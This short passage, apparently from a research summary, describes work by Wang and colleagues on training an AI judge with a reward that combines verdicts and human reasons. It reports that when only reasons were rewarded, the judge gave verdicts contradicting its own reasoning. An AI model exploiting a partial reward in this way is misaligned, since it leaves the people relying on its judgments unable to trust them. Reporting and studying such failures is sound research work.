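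Both parts of the reward were necessary. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Unlike the verdict-only reward, the combined reward requires human explanations for the training pairs. Wang and colleagues doubt that language models can supply these explanations yet, because even the best models recovered few of the human reasons.
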